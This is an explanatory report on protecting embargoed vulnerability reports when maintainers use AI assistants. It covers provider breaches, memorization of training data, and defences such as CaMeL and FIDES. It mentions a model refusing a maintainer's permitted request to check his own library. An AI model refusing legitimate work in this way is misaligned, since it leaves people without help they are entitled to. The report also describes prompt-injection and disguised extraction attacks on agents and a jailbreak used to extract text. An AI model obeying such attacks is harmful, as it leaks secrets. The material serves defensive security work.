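Customers can set OpenRouter to use only endpoints labeled zero-data-retention, or to exclude providers that may store data. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) explains that opting out of training alone doesn't prevent storage, because that setting still allows providers that keep the text without training on it.

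### What the study can't show

Dragos can detect a reader only if the reader uses a planted secret. Someone who read a vulnerability report and built an exploit from it would leave no trace in this test. The thieves it caught wanted cloud accounts, and they might have ignored or sold a bug report stolen at the same time. The method therefore gives a minimum number of leaks. Because Dragos chose which services to test and how often, the results don't show how likely a particular provider is to leak a particular report.

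An opened web address is also weaker evidence than a used password, because it shows that software extracted the address, but people may never have seen the rest of the text. MiniMax describes an automated security system that extracts addresses this way, and reports finding no sign that prompts or answers reached third parties.

One incident did involve people. Twenty-four days after Dragos sent a prompt containing a secret web address, someone posted the address in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Because Dragos had otherwise given the provider only the first eight characters of the address, it concluded that someone was reading a stored copy of the full prompt. A security log that kept only web addresses would also explain how someone had the full address, and the people who opened it may have been staff looking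 into Dragos's complaint. Either way, some record of the request lasted longer than the 14 days that linux-distros allows for an embargo.

No public evidence places any of the three breaches at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Dragos says all three occurred at hosting providers, and Together AI and Phala both run models that other companies developed. But since Dragos doesn't name the three providers, its study can't rule out a breach at the leading laboratories, and a lack of detected thefts wouldn't prove that nobody was reading. The study also recorded large US providers returning to planted addresses. One was still visiting an address more than two months after a single request to its search service.

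Moore recommends buying access directly from the model's developer if a project can't run a model itself. That removes the router and reseller from the path, although the project still has to trust the developer and its suppliers.

One breach went unnoticed for four months, longer than any embargo limit described so far. A coordinator can't give the urgent alert Openwall requires after a leak if the provider doesn't know it has an intruder.

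### When a provider stores what it promised not to

People using a product may not know which company supplies its AI. Notion, a workplace app for notes and documents, used the inference provider Fireworks AI to run some of its models and to classify customers' AI chats for a feature called Insights. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports two intrusions at Fireworks in October. In the second, attackers broke into a cloud company that hosted Fireworks' research machines and used that access to reach Fireworks on 24 October.

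Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) confirms that the stolen data included transcripts of customers' chats with its assistant. The transcripts came from fewer than 1% of its workspaces, and most had no label showing who wrote them. The missing labels would do little to protect an embargoed report, since a description of a flaw is just as useful to an attacker without the author's name.

Fireworks had promised in its contract not to keep Notion's data. KIberblick's *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet* (2026) quotes Notion as saying it discovered that the services it used had retained data anyway. Notion had promised its enterprise customers zero retention, but this covered requests to model providers, not features such as Insights, which need stored chats. Even a coordinator who understood the promise correctly could have been wrong about where the text was.

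The notifications also came too late to protect a short embargo. Fireworks first told Notion on 2 November that attackers had taken a small dataset, which turned out to be invented test data. On 6 November it warned that real customer data might be involved, and Notion wrote to affected customers on 9 November. That was 16 days after the second intrusion, so a linux-distros embargo could have begun and ended in that time.

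Zero data retention is still worth having. If a provider really deletes the text, a later break-in can't expose it, and no samples can be left in a test repository like Together's. But zero retention can't protect the text while the model is processing it.

### What the leading companies keep

The largest AI companies separate personal accounts from business ones. The table shows their published terms as of the end of 2025. Anthropic has changed its memory rules more than once since then, so a coordinator should check the current training and retention terms before each embargo.

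| Account | Training on conversations | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, personal | If the user allows it | Up to five years if the user allows training, otherwise normally 30 days after deletion |
| ChatGPT, personal | By default, unless the user opts out | Until the user deletes the chat, then normally up to 30 days |
| Gemini, personal | By default, with human review of some chats | Up to three years for chats that a reviewer has seen, even if the user deletes them |
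| Business accounts and paid developer access | Not by default | Often up to 30 days for developer requests, or none under a special agreement |

The privacy of a product can depend on whether the user pays for it. Google's terms for developers allowed it to use free-tier requests to improve its products, and to have human reviewers read some of them, but did not allow this for paid-tier requests. A volunteer project that picks the free tier to save money could give embargoed reports less protection than a company on the paid tier gives its routine email.

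Even when a ChatGPT user has opted out of training, OpenAI's terms let the company train on a whole conversation once the user clicks the thumbs-up button on an answer.

Embargo work is unusually likely to trigger a provider's misuse filters, because an exploit looks the same whether a maintainer or a criminal sends it. Claude Fable refused Madhavapeddy's request to examine his own library for flaws. Anthropic's 2025 terms let it keep a conversation for up to two years if its filters flagged a violation. A provider may therefore keep a maintainer's conversation about testing an exploit file longer than an ordinary one, and its staff are more likely to read it.

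Courts can also make providers keep data longer. In May 2025, a US judge hearing *The New York Times*' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered personal accounts and ordinary developer requests, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or customers with zero data retention agreements. OpenAI's duty to save new conversations ended that September.

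In a later ruling, the court required OpenAI to give the other side's lawyers a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. Legal disclosure is usually too slow to threaten an embargo, and those conversations dated from 2024 or earlier. A promise to delete text after 30 days can still fail for reasons the provider doesn't control.

### Can a flaw come back through training?

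In the first of the April 2026 mailing-list posts, Stanley warned that if the operators of public AI services train on what people type, a maintainer who asks for help with an embargoed fix might eventually make the flaw easier for other users to find.

Training slightly adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, so that it predicts each passage of its training text better. The model doesn't store the text as documents in a database. Most passages have only a faint effect, but the model can memorise some well enough to reproduce them word for word.

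Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues showed in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021) that a language model can reproduce text it was trained on. They generated 600,000 pieces of text with OpenAI's GPT-2, checked 1,800 that seemed likely to be memorised, and found that 604 were, including some with people's contact details. Some of the memorised text came from a single document, though it often appeared many times within it.

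Two years later, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, asked ChatGPT to repeat one word forever. It eventually began printing text from its training data instead, and about $200 worth of requests produced more than 10,000 memorised passages. The researchers couldn't choose which passages came out, so the method would have been a poor way to look for a secret about one particular software library.

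In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022), Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel found that models produced a passage that appeared ten times in their training data about 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once. Training on each copy pushes the model slightly further towards that exact wording.

Newer experiments support this. For *Hubble* (2025), Wei, Godbole and colleagues inserted invented private details into the training text of open models. The models memorised a detail less well when it made up a smaller share of the text, and could forget it if it didn't appear again later in training. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues recovered nearly all of the first *Harry Potter* book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after getting past its safeguards. Many copies and quotations of that book are online, but an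 embargoed report should have very few.

Agents weaken that protection, because a 40-step task can put 40 copies of a report into a provider's logs. Developers normally remove duplicates before training, which should catch most of these copies. This is less likely to catch descriptions of the same flaw that several distributors' assistants have worded differently. These studies also test mainly for exact wording, and an attacker would need much less. If a model only became more likely to point to the file reader as the source of a flaw, that would be a grade 4 hint. None of the experiments shows how likely that is after training on one conversation.

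For the secret to get out this way, a model trained on it must also reach the public before the embargo ends. Colleagues told Stanley that new data took about six months to get into public models. Stanley's projects limit embargoes to 90 days, so by that estimate the flaw would be disclosed before the model was released. Stanley doubted that every service was that slow or would remain so.

Release dates support the doubt. OpenAI released GPT-5 about ten months after its training data ended, but Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 only about two months after. With a two-month delay, a flaw typed into a chat on the first day of a 90-day embargo could be in a public model for the last 30 days, if the chat fell just before the data cutoff and the company trained on very recent chats. The 30- and 45-day limits that Anthropic has announced for 2027 would expire before such a model appeared.

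Some companies train on user data much sooner. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025) describes how Cursor, which makes a coding tool, updated its code-completion model several times a day using people's reactions to its suggestions. That training rewards suggestions that users accept, so it should teach the model far less about a particular piece of code than training on the code itself. Still, a coordinator can't assume a six-month delay for every tool.

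A business account that excludes training should prevent leaks through training, if the provider keeps its promise. Stanley was sceptical that providers would always manage to, and Fireworks' retained chats show why. Even so, a thief copying live requests can have the report within seconds and try a stolen key within hours, while training takes weeks or months and the resulting model may never reproduce the flaw.

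## Which technical safeguards keep embargoed information in?

The most dependable safeguard is to give an assistant that can read an embargoed report no way to send anything out. This protects the report from probing questions, hidden instructions and accidental leaks better than any instruction to the model does. It doesn't protect the report from an intruder at the provider, because the report has already left the project by the time the model reads it. Protecting against such an intruder requires running the model on the project's own machines or on specially sealed hardware.

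### Asking a model and blocking a transfer

A project can ask a model to keep a secret, or use ordinary software to block its transfer. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches. One set of instructions told an agent to check who was asking for information, then wait for the data owner's consent. Earlier attacks had extracted only 1.9% to 3.0% of the protected items.

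The researchers then tried attacks that didn't look like requests for information. In one, the attacker shared a document with a blank section and invited the agent to contribute. In another, the attacker asked the agent to clean up a list of real and invented records, and the entries it refused to delete were the real ones. These attacks extracted 43.8% to 75.6% of the items, because the model never detected that its instructions applied. A stranger could try the same with the parsing library by posting a list of supposed weak spots and asking the assistant to remove the wrong ones.

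The researchers' own defence, FlowSeal, checks every attempt to write or share something, regardless of how the model interprets the request. With FlowSeal, leaks fell to between 0% and 3.3%, and the agent completed 72.4% of ordinary tasks, compared with 75.9% under the best instruction-based defence. FlowSeal still uses a separate model to judge whether a text reveals a protected record, and the researchers didn't test it against prompt injection.

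### Labels that follow the data

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes software that labels every item an agent takes in, passes the labels on to anything derived from it, and checks them before the agent uses a tool. The software does not judge the text itself.

A secrecy label can be a list of permitted readers. If a text draws on two items, only people on both lists may read it. In the parsing library example, the coordinator, the maintainers and the distributors may read the private report, and everyone may read a public issue. If the assistant reads both and then writes a comment, only those permitted to read the private report may read the comment. The issue tracker is public, so the software blocks the assistant from posting the comment there.

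The label depends on where a text came from, so it covers faint hints as well as direct quotations. It also blocks harmless text for the same reason, so once the assistant has read the private report, it can't even post "thanks, we'll look into it". *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes the extreme case, label explosion, in which everything carries every label and the labels become useless.

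A second label records whether an item is trusted. Text from strangers is untrusted, and so is anything it has influenced. Software can then stop untrusted text from triggering important actions, which limits prompt injection.

### How CaMeL works

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) separates the model that plans the work from the model that reads untrusted text. Willison (2025) explains the design, which builds on his earlier proposal, in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. If the coordinator asks whether the newest public issue matches a private report, one model plans the comparison and the other reads the public issue.

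1. A planning model sees only the coordinator's request. It writes a short program that fetches the issue and the reports, compares them and sends the coordinator the answer.
2. Ordinary software runs the program one step at a time.
3. For the comparison, the software gives the texts to a second model that has no tools. Hidden instructions in the issue can distort this model's answer but can't make it post anything.
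4. The software records where each piece of data came from and who may read it.
5. Before every tool call, it checks those records against the project's rules.

Willison's earlier design lacked the last two steps. If a program took an email address from an untrusted message, an attacker could substitute another address and receive the document. CaMeL records that the address came from an untrusted source, so it can block the email or ask the user before sending it.

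*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a check of the whole program before any of it runs. A project could use this check to reject any program that would post a comment without the coordinator's approval. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends the design to several agents working together.

### How FIDES works

CaMeL's planning model can't change its plan after seeing tool results. Microsoft's FIDES, presented in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025), is more flexible.

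1. Each tool result arrives with a secrecy label and a trust label.
2. If the result is more secret or less trusted than what the planning model has already seen, the software stores it and shows the model only a name for it.
3. The model can pass the stored text to another tool without reading it, or have a second model answer a question about it.
4. The model can also open the text. Everything it does afterwards then carries that text's labels.
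5. The software checks the labels before each tool call and blocks any call that breaks a rule.

FIDES can also treat short answers more leniently. A yes-or-no answer has little room for hidden instructions, so a project's rules may let the planning model act on it. That is reasonable as a defense against hidden instructions but risky for secrecy, since a few such answers can reveal where the flaw is.

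In May 2026, Microsoft released FIDES as an experimental part of its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes an agent similar to the parsing library's assistant. The agent sorts public issues, and a hidden instruction in one of them makes it read a private file and try to post the contents in a comment. Because the file is labeled private, FIDES blocks the comment or sends it to a person for approval.

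A project would need to check three settings before relying on this for an embargo. First, the toolkit treats a tool without labels as trusted and public, so forgetting to label the private tracker would leave it unprotected. Second, GitHub's labels for agents mark content from private projects as trusted, even though strangers write many private vulnerability reports. Third, one of Microsoft's sample rules lets a message go to anyone if nothing untrusted influenced it, assuming the user meant to share it. That rule would allow an accidental leak, such as a post about the project's plans that draws on the tracker. An embargo needs a stricter rule that blocks public posts after the assistant has read the tracker, whoever asked for them.

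### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

Researchers tested both systems on AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and chat software. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) summarises CaMeL's result. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) later tested CaMeL on 60 harder tasks, a third of which involved managing GitHub projects.

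| System and test | Successful attacks | Tasks completed | Tasks completed without the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL on AgentDojo (Narisetty and colleagues) | None of the kind it covers | 77% | 84% |
| CaMeL on AgentDyn (Li and colleagues) | None | 0% with all four models | 10% to 60%, depending on the model |
| FIDES on AgentDojo (Costa and colleagues) | None | 41% to 59%, depending on the setting | 70% to 99% |

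CaMeL completed none of AgentDyn's tasks because they all require the agent to change its plan after reading something. Only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require this. Investigating a bug report is more like AgentDyn's tasks, since the next step depends on what the report contains. Comparing new issues with a private report is a fixed routine, so it should suit CaMeL. CaMeL also needs rules written for each setting, which is why *AutoDojo* (2026) left it out of a similar test.

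The checks in FIDES matter more than hiding text. Without any protection, 152 attacks succeeded, compared with 21 with hiding alone and none with the checks. The FIDES figures in the table come from GPT-4o, and OpenAI's o1 completed more tasks. But the researchers hid text only when it was untrusted, not when it was secret, so their test is better evidence about hijacking than about confidentiality.

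Later tests found a few successful attacks against CaMeL. *CapLite* (2026), a study of small models, counted 20 in 13,935 attempts. In that study, CaMeL used 93,700 tokens per task, compared with 28,000 for an unprotected agent. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), 2.5% of new attacks succeeded against CaMeL and 17.5% against an unprotected agent, but CaMeL completed only 27.5% of the tasks. A filter called PromptArmor let through 7.5% of the attacks, and the agent using it completed 90% of the tasks. FIDES can cost more to run than CaMeL. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), 17 computer tasks cost $5.40 with CaMeL and $76.07 with FIDES.

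A single leak can break an embargo, so completing fewer tasks is usually a smaller loss than risking one, because the coordinator can do the rest by hand. Outside embargoes, an office might reasonably choose the filter for its convenience.

### What labels miss

Labels control what an agent sends, but its behaviour can also leak information. Costa and colleagues state that FIDES doesn't cover information revealed by the order of an agent's actions, their timing or the size of its network messages. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Liang, Deng and colleagues (2026) found that an agent's choice among permitted web pages can reveal its private topic. They found that FIDES barely reduces this leak, but that fetching pages without regard to the topic helps.

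The parsing library's assistant could leak this way without mentioning the flaw. If it answers most issues within a minute but leaves every report of a crash in the file reader to the coordinator, a regular visitor may notice the difference.

Narisetty and colleagues also warn that most tests of these systems use attacks written beforehand, as did the early tests of defences that later failed. They adapted an attack to Progent, a related defence that limits which tools an agent may use. The adapted attack succeeded in 2.6% of cases, and the standard attack in 4.2%. This result is encouraging, but they tried only one kind of adapted attack on one small model, and their company builds security tools of this type.

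### Simpler safeguards

Using a separate session for each embargo gives a project much of this protection without research software. A model can't reveal a report that isn't in its context, and a successful attack exposes one report at most. However, the assistant can't compare reports from different embargoes. Separation fails if the product's memory carries notes from one session to another.

The next step is to remove the tools that send data out. *The Framing Gap* (2026) notes that a fixed list of permitted destinations blocks leaks to anywhere else without judging the text, but also blocks legitimate traffic. Removing only the comment tool isn't enough, because a web request can also carry the secret, and *Silent Egress* (2026) shows that checking the agent's written answers misses this kind of leak. Data can also leak through a permitted destination, as in the CamoLeak demonstration.

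Human approval can catch hints that software wouldn't recognise, because the coordinator knows what is secret. But approval takes time, and people who see too many requests start approving them without reading. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, counted how many approvals agents needed for the AgentDojo tasks they completed. An agent that asked before every important action needed about 48 approvals, while FIDES, which asked only when a label check failed, needed about 19.

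In Prudentia, the researchers' own system, the agent knows the rules and plans around them. With another model, Prudentia needed roughly half as many approvals as FIDES (19.2 compared with 36.8), but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% compared with 75.7%). Prudentia has no option to permanently declare data public, because whether sharing is proper depends on the situation. A coordinator can likewise approve each comment rather than the assistant's general use of the tracker. Approval still fails when a true, ordinary-looking sentence hints at embargoed information.

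Running an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on the project's own machines keeps the report away from routers and providers. But the project has to buy and maintain the hardware, and many of these models leak secrets more easily than the best commercial ones. Protecting a small model can also make it much less useful. When Narisetty and colleagues ran one on a single server, the Progent safeguard cut the share of tasks it completed from 45.2% to 27.1%. The project also needs to install the server's security updates promptly, as the NEAR AI intrusion showed.

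Willison points out that CaMeL's design allows a compromise in which a small local model reads the private text and a stronger hosted model writes the plan from the user's request alone. The coordinator then has to keep the secret out of the request, for example by asking for a comparison with "report 12" rather than "the length-field bug".

Sealed hardware (a trusted execution environment) lets a project use a provider's computers without letting the provider's staff read the text. The processor encrypts the memory the model uses. Before sending anything, the project's software checks a signed statement of what the machine is running. Using sealed hardware limits the choice of providers and requires trust in the chip maker. It also doesn't help if the provider sets up the server wrongly, as Phala did, or if the software inside it has a flaw. In October 2025, researchers demonstrated an attack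 called TEE.fail, which extracted secret keys from sealed Intel and AMD systems using equipment costing under $1,000. The attacker needs physical access to the server, which a provider's staff may have.

Canary tokens detect leaks but don't prevent them. The coordinator could put a different fake password or web address in each recipient's copy of the report, so that any use of it shows which copy leaked. Auriemma's data packet accidentally helped in a similar way in the 2012 Microsoft leak. Tokens cost little, and an early alarm would give the group time to bring the release forward. But they don't detect a thief who never uses the token, as in the Dragos study, and a security scanner can set off a false alarm.

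### The parsing library with safeguards

The coordinator can give the report to a private assistant that can't reach the outside world, and use a separate public assistant, which never sees the report, for work that needs outside access.

| Tool or feature | Private assistant | Public assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Private tracker | Reads one embargoed report per session | No access |
| Public issues | Receives plain-text copies from ordinary software | Reads them directly |
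| Web search | Removed | Allowed |
| Public comments | Removed | Answers routine questions; sends only a fixed acknowledgement to crash reports and security questions |
| Code | Drafts the fix in a private copy | Reads public code |
| Memory | Switched off, with no searchable chat history | Allowed, because it sees nothing private |
| Links and images in answers | Shown as plain text, so nothing loads | Allowed |
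| Model | Runs on the project's own machine if possible | Hosted by a provider |

The fixed acknowledgement is necessary because the public assistant might rediscover the flaw independently. A user's crash report and the public code could be enough for it to spot the missing length check, and it would have no reason to withhold the finding. The coordinator should use the acknowledgement all year so that its appearance doesn't reveal an embargo.

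The private assistant compares each new issue with the report and tells only the coordinator whether they match. The coordinator then writes any further public reply by hand.

| Route | Effect | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong judgement | Narrowed | The coordinator could copy a hint into a public reply, or the public assistant could describe the flaw in answer to a question that looks routine |
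| Extraction | Closed | Strangers can question only the assistant that has no report |
| Prompt injection | Narrowed | Hidden text can't send the report out, but it can make the private assistant miss a match or write a bad fix |
| Memory | Closed, if the settings work as described | The coordinator has to check them before each embargo |
| Provider | Closed with a local model; untouched with an ordinary hosted one; narrowed with sealed hardware | The project has to secure its own server, or trust the provider |

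With this arrangement, the coordinator loses some of the time the original assistant saved, mostly on crash reports. A single assistant with FIDES-style labels wouldn't save much more, because once it had read the tracker, every public comment would need approval until a new session began.

The private assistant's draft fix needs careful review before release, because a malicious report could have influenced it. After the release, the coordinator can give the public assistant the published advisory and let it answer questions about the flaw.

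## What rules do software projects and AI companies set for AI use under embargo?

The main embargo rules barely cover AI assistants, so a project that splits its work between a private and a public assistant does so by choice. The Linux kernel's rules address bugs found using AI, which reporters are supposed to treat as public. The linux-distros rules don't mention AI, but their limits on sharing appear to rule out assistants that run on another company's computers. AI companies' disclosure policies cover flaws that the companies themselves find, not the embargoed reports that customers send to their models.

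### The debate on oss-security

On 28 April 2026, Stanley asked other members of oss-security how they were handling AI and suggested two possible changes. Projects could stop embargoing flaws that researchers found with AI, on the assumption that others could easily find them too. For flaws still under embargo, developers would write the fixes and announcements without AI. Stanley also asked whether shorter embargoes would reduce the risk. Colleagues who preferred existing practice pointed to business contracts that restrict what an AI company may do with the text it receives.

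If maintainers keep AI out, the AI provider never receives the report, so it can't train on the text or lose it to an intruder. Jacob Bachmeyer, replying to Stanley, wanted to ban only cloud services, whose use "should be assumed to break an embargo", and saw no problem with models that run locally. He predicted that attackers would target the cloud services if maintainers commonly used them for embargoed work. Dragos later found intrusions at three hosting companies, which supports his warning, although the intruders seemed to want cloud accounts rather than bug reports.

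A ban would be hard to introduce. In a summary on 29 April, Stanley said that maintainers were resisting giving up AI and that the flood of reports was causing accidental breaches. Taking AI away from these overloaded maintainers could therefore lead to more accidents, unless they had a local model to use instead.

The argument for contracts is that maintainers can get AI help while the provider promises not to train on their text or let it reach other customers. In the thread Stanley started, Jeffrey Walton quoted Anthropic's advice to use models for judging reports, spotting duplicates and drafting fixes. He added that a project doing this needs thorough tests, because people may check less of the work themselves.

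Stanley doubted that every provider would be willing and competent enough to keep such promises. Greg Dahlman, in another reply to Stanley, thought training was a minor worry because a 14-day embargo ends long before a new model is ready. He was more concerned about agent tools, and quoted the company behind the coding tool Cursor as saying that its agent could read files without confirmation. A contract with the provider does not stop an agent from opening a private report and posting part of it.

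Shorter embargoes leave less time for leaks, with or without AI. But Dahlman argued in April that AI had sped up finding flaws more than fixing them. He wrote that even on simple tests, models produced code that was both correct and secure only about half the time. Models have improved since then, but a deadline still has to leave time for someone to check the fix.

### The case for giving up embargoes

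Willy Tarreau, a Linux kernel developer who also wrote the web traffic software HAProxy, told the list that embargoes "now play against security". While a project waits, its users stay exposed to anyone who finds the same flaw. He argued that an attacker doesn't need the strongest model, because a determined person can run a small one several times and guide it. Tarreau now releases his fixes without an embargo and leaves unneeded details out of their descriptions.

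Public handling also lets more people help with the fix, which Stanley gave as a reason for it. In May, Bachmeyer added that the work of keeping a flaw secret can delay the fix. He quoted Clemens Lang, who works on cryptography at Red Hat and had seen several groups using AI report the same flaw while it was still under embargo.

Some replies raised serious objections to this approach. Dahlman distinguished a flaw found with a small model on a home computer from one that costs Anthropic tens of thousands of dollars to find. Publishing the second kind could give attackers something they would not have found themselves. An account called ROI AI argued that public reports also put maintainers under more time pressure. Bachmeyer suspected that the account was an automated marketing tool, but the argument is reasonable either way.

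Another problem with quiet fixes is that leaving out the explanation may hide a fix from distributors more effectively than from attackers. In a message that Demi Marie Obenour quoted in the thread Stanley began, Yves-Alexis Perez of Debian wrote that distributors miss security fixes when nobody tells them which changes matter. They don't have time to read every change to every project. Attackers can have AI agents do that reading, and Pu and colleagues' agent triggered many Linux flaws using only the changed code.

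Stanley ended the summary without adopting a ban or abandoning embargoes. Stanley provisionally advised colleagues to avoid embargoes unless necessary, and to be careful with public AI services when working under one.

Whether a researcher used AI is only a rough guide to how easily others will find the flaw. A project could get better evidence by having a local model search the code without hints from the report. If the model found the flaw quickly, a long embargo would offer little protection. A failed search would be weaker evidence, because an attacker might have a better model or search for longer.

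### The Linux kernel's rule

Tarreau's view is now part of the kernel's rules. According to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Merges New Linux Kernel Security Bug Guidelines*, Tarreau wrote the new text and Torvalds, who leads the project, accepted it. The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* page requires anyone who finds a bug with AI help to "treat it as public", on the grounds that such bugs "systematically surface simultaneously across multiple researchers, often on the same day".

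Under the rule, reporters must withhold the reproducer (the code or steps that trigger the bug) and mention only that they have one. Maintainers can then ask for it privately. If the parsing library adopted this rule for a flaw found with AI, the component and the type of mistake (grade 5 on the list of hints) would be public from the first day, but the file that crashes the library (grade 8) would stay private.

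According to the page, reporters should also have their AI assistant read it, but its instructions for the assistant are inconsistent. One passage is written as if the report will go to a public mailing list. Under another, the assistant should address the report and reproducer only to the maintainers and send only the patch to the list. An assistant could follow either passage and prepare the report for the wrong audience, so the person sending it has to check the addresses.

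For bugs that aren't yet public, the kernel team prefers to release a fix as soon as it is ready. It may wait up to seven days if the reporter or an affected party asks, or 14 days in exceptional cases. The team keeps the discussion confidential permanently, so an assistant that helps with these reports would have to keep protecting them after the embargo. This differs from the parsing library's assistant, which can explain the flaw once users have the fix.

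The page doesn't make clear whether maintainers may use AI to fix a privately reported bug. They may share embargoed information with "trusted individuals in order to develop a fix", which could hardly describe an AI company. The page also discourages heavily formatted reports because people may open them in online viewers, which it calls unacceptable for a confidential report. The same reasoning would rule out a hosted AI service, but the page doesn't include that rule.

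### DNS projects and their embargoes

On 20 May, Alan Coopersmith of Oracle told Stanley and the rest of the list that other overloaded maintainers seemed to agree about giving up embargoes. He cited the kernel's page and a presentation by developers of DNS servers, the programs that translate website names into network addresses.

*Brace for Upgrades* (Špaček, Lexis and colleagues, 2026) reports that the PowerDNS project had published 30 numbered vulnerabilities by mid-May, compared with eight in all of 2025. For Unbound, another DNS server, the count had risen from three to 11. The developers of BIND, one of the most widely used DNS servers, had examined 130 outside reports, of which fewer than 10% were valid vulnerabilities, and still had 500 internal findings to examine.

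The presentation's slide on embargoes warned of independent rediscovery and ended with "Embargos not upheld", which could mean that the projects had stopped using embargoes or that people were breaking them. The practice at ISC, which develops BIND and employs two of the presenters, supports the second reading, at least for BIND. ISC's *Prepare for more frequent BIND security updates* (2026), published five days before the presentation, explains that its developers write fixes in a private repository and make them public right before release. ISC also gives early notice of flaws that score 7 or higher on the standard ten-point severity scale.

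On the day Coopersmith posted, ISC (2026) disclosed six BIND flaws and announced the end of their embargo. The DNS developers shared Stanley's worry, but ISC hadn't adopted the proposed remedy.

### Who counts as an outsider?

The linux-distros rules published by Openwall forbid members from sharing a report beyond "the need-to-know within your distro's team" without the reporter's explicit approval. Members must not show it even to the rest of their own company. Anyone who receives it must first agree to the same terms. A hosted AI provider is outside the team, and its ordinary customer terms are unlikely to match the list's. On a plain reading, a distributor's engineer who pastes a report into a hosted assistant breaks the embargo, even if the provider deletes the text immediately.

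The list's use of encryption supports this reading. Its server encrypts each message separately for each member, so the companies that carry the email can't read the contents. An engineer who gives the decrypted text to an AI provider removes that protection. The rules also wouldn't permit training a general-purpose model on a report.

List members still have good reason to want AI help, because they are expected to share tasks such as checking whether the same mistake appears elsewhere in the program or in similar software. Models are useful for both checks. A member could use one within the rules by running it on the distributor's own machines, provided that only people with a need to know could access the records.

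These restrictions apply only to members, not to the person who sends in the report. The parsing library's coordinator could use an AI service without breaking the list's rules, but the distributors who receive the report could not. The coordinator could remove the doubt by stating in the first message which kinds of AI service, if any, members may use.

### The Traffic Light Protocol

Openwall also states its limits using the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of labels for how widely recipients may share information. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, maintains the standard. The current version took effect in August 2022, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

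The Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) has four labels. TLP:RED restricts information to the individual recipients, and TLP:CLEAR allows anyone to see it. TLP:GREEN allows sharing within a wider professional community but not in public. NCSC-NL's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* explains that TLP:AMBER allows sharing within the recipient's organisation or with its customers, if they need to know. A linux-distros report is TLP:AMBER, except that members may not share it with customers or the rest of their organisation.

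An AI provider is normally neither part of the recipient's organisation nor its customer, so TLP:AMBER seems to exclude it too. But a strict reading would also exclude the outside email and storage companies where many organisations already keep such material. EGI, a European federation of research computing centres, notes in its copy of the rules that the source may add restrictions, which recipients must follow. A finder could therefore avoid the ambiguity by labelling a report TLP:AMBER and adding "do not enter this into a hosted AI service".

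France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, gives more detailed advice, though it doesn't mention AI. Its *Frequently asked questions* combines TLP with a second set of labels, PAP, which limits what recipients may do with information. The answers apply only to information ANSSI produces, but three of them suggest how an agency might treat AI services.

| Proposed use | ANSSI's answer | What it suggests for AI |
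|---|---|---|
| Share TLP:AMBER information with a critical supplier | "No, unless there is a contractual framework" that binds both sides to ANSSI's limits | An ordinary chat account wouldn't be enough, but a strict business contract might be |
| Submit PAP:AMBER information to an online analysis service that may share it | No | The project should avoid services that can reuse what customers type |
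| Use TLP:AMBER and PAP:AMBER information for real-time detection in the cloud | Only if the customer keeps exclusive control of its data | The contract has to cover staff access and training as well as storage |

This resembles the position of Stanley's colleagues who relied on business contracts. But a provider may not do what its contract requires. Fireworks, for example, kept Notion's data after promising not to.

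### Flaws that AI companies find

AI companies decide for themselves how long to keep their models' findings secret and who may see them. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets no fixed deadline, and OpenAI normally waits for the maintainer's consent before publishing. That gives maintainers more time, but a finding can stay secret much longer than under Anthropic's or Google's rules.

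| Company | When the details normally become public | Who may see them earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | At a fixed deadline, or earlier if there is a patch | Outside firms that check the findings, and an outside coordinator if the maintainer doesn't reply |
| OpenAI | When the maintainer agrees | A restricted internal group, OpenAI teams that use the affected software, and sometimes government agencies |
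| Google's Project Zero | At a fixed deadline | Usually only the team and a few engineers who work with it |

OpenAI may tell government agencies or other response bodies, inside or outside the United States, about a flaw without the maintainer's consent. Its staff also check whether OpenAI uses the affected software and involve the relevant teams if it does, so OpenAI could protect its own systems before other users know of the flaw. Project Zero (2019, updated July 2025) says other Google staff normally don't see its reports unless the flaw is in a Google product. It also asks vendors not to share reports with third parties unnecessarily, partly because it has seen such sharing increase the risk of leaks.

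OpenAI's written policy on human review is stricter than Anthropic's. It requires a security engineer to check every report of a flaw that an automated system found. Anthropic commits only to having a researcher "generally" confirm findings, and it labels reports that come from AI. About 63% of the reports on Anthropic's dashboard went to maintainers without an independent check by an outside firm.

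Anthropic's shorter disclosure deadlines for 2027 don't cover findings that no person has reviewed, including those from OSS Scanner, its free scanning service for open-source projects. Anthropic didn't say which deadline those findings follow (Zorz, 2026, *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*), so a maintainer who receives one can't tell from the new policy how long the company will keep it private.

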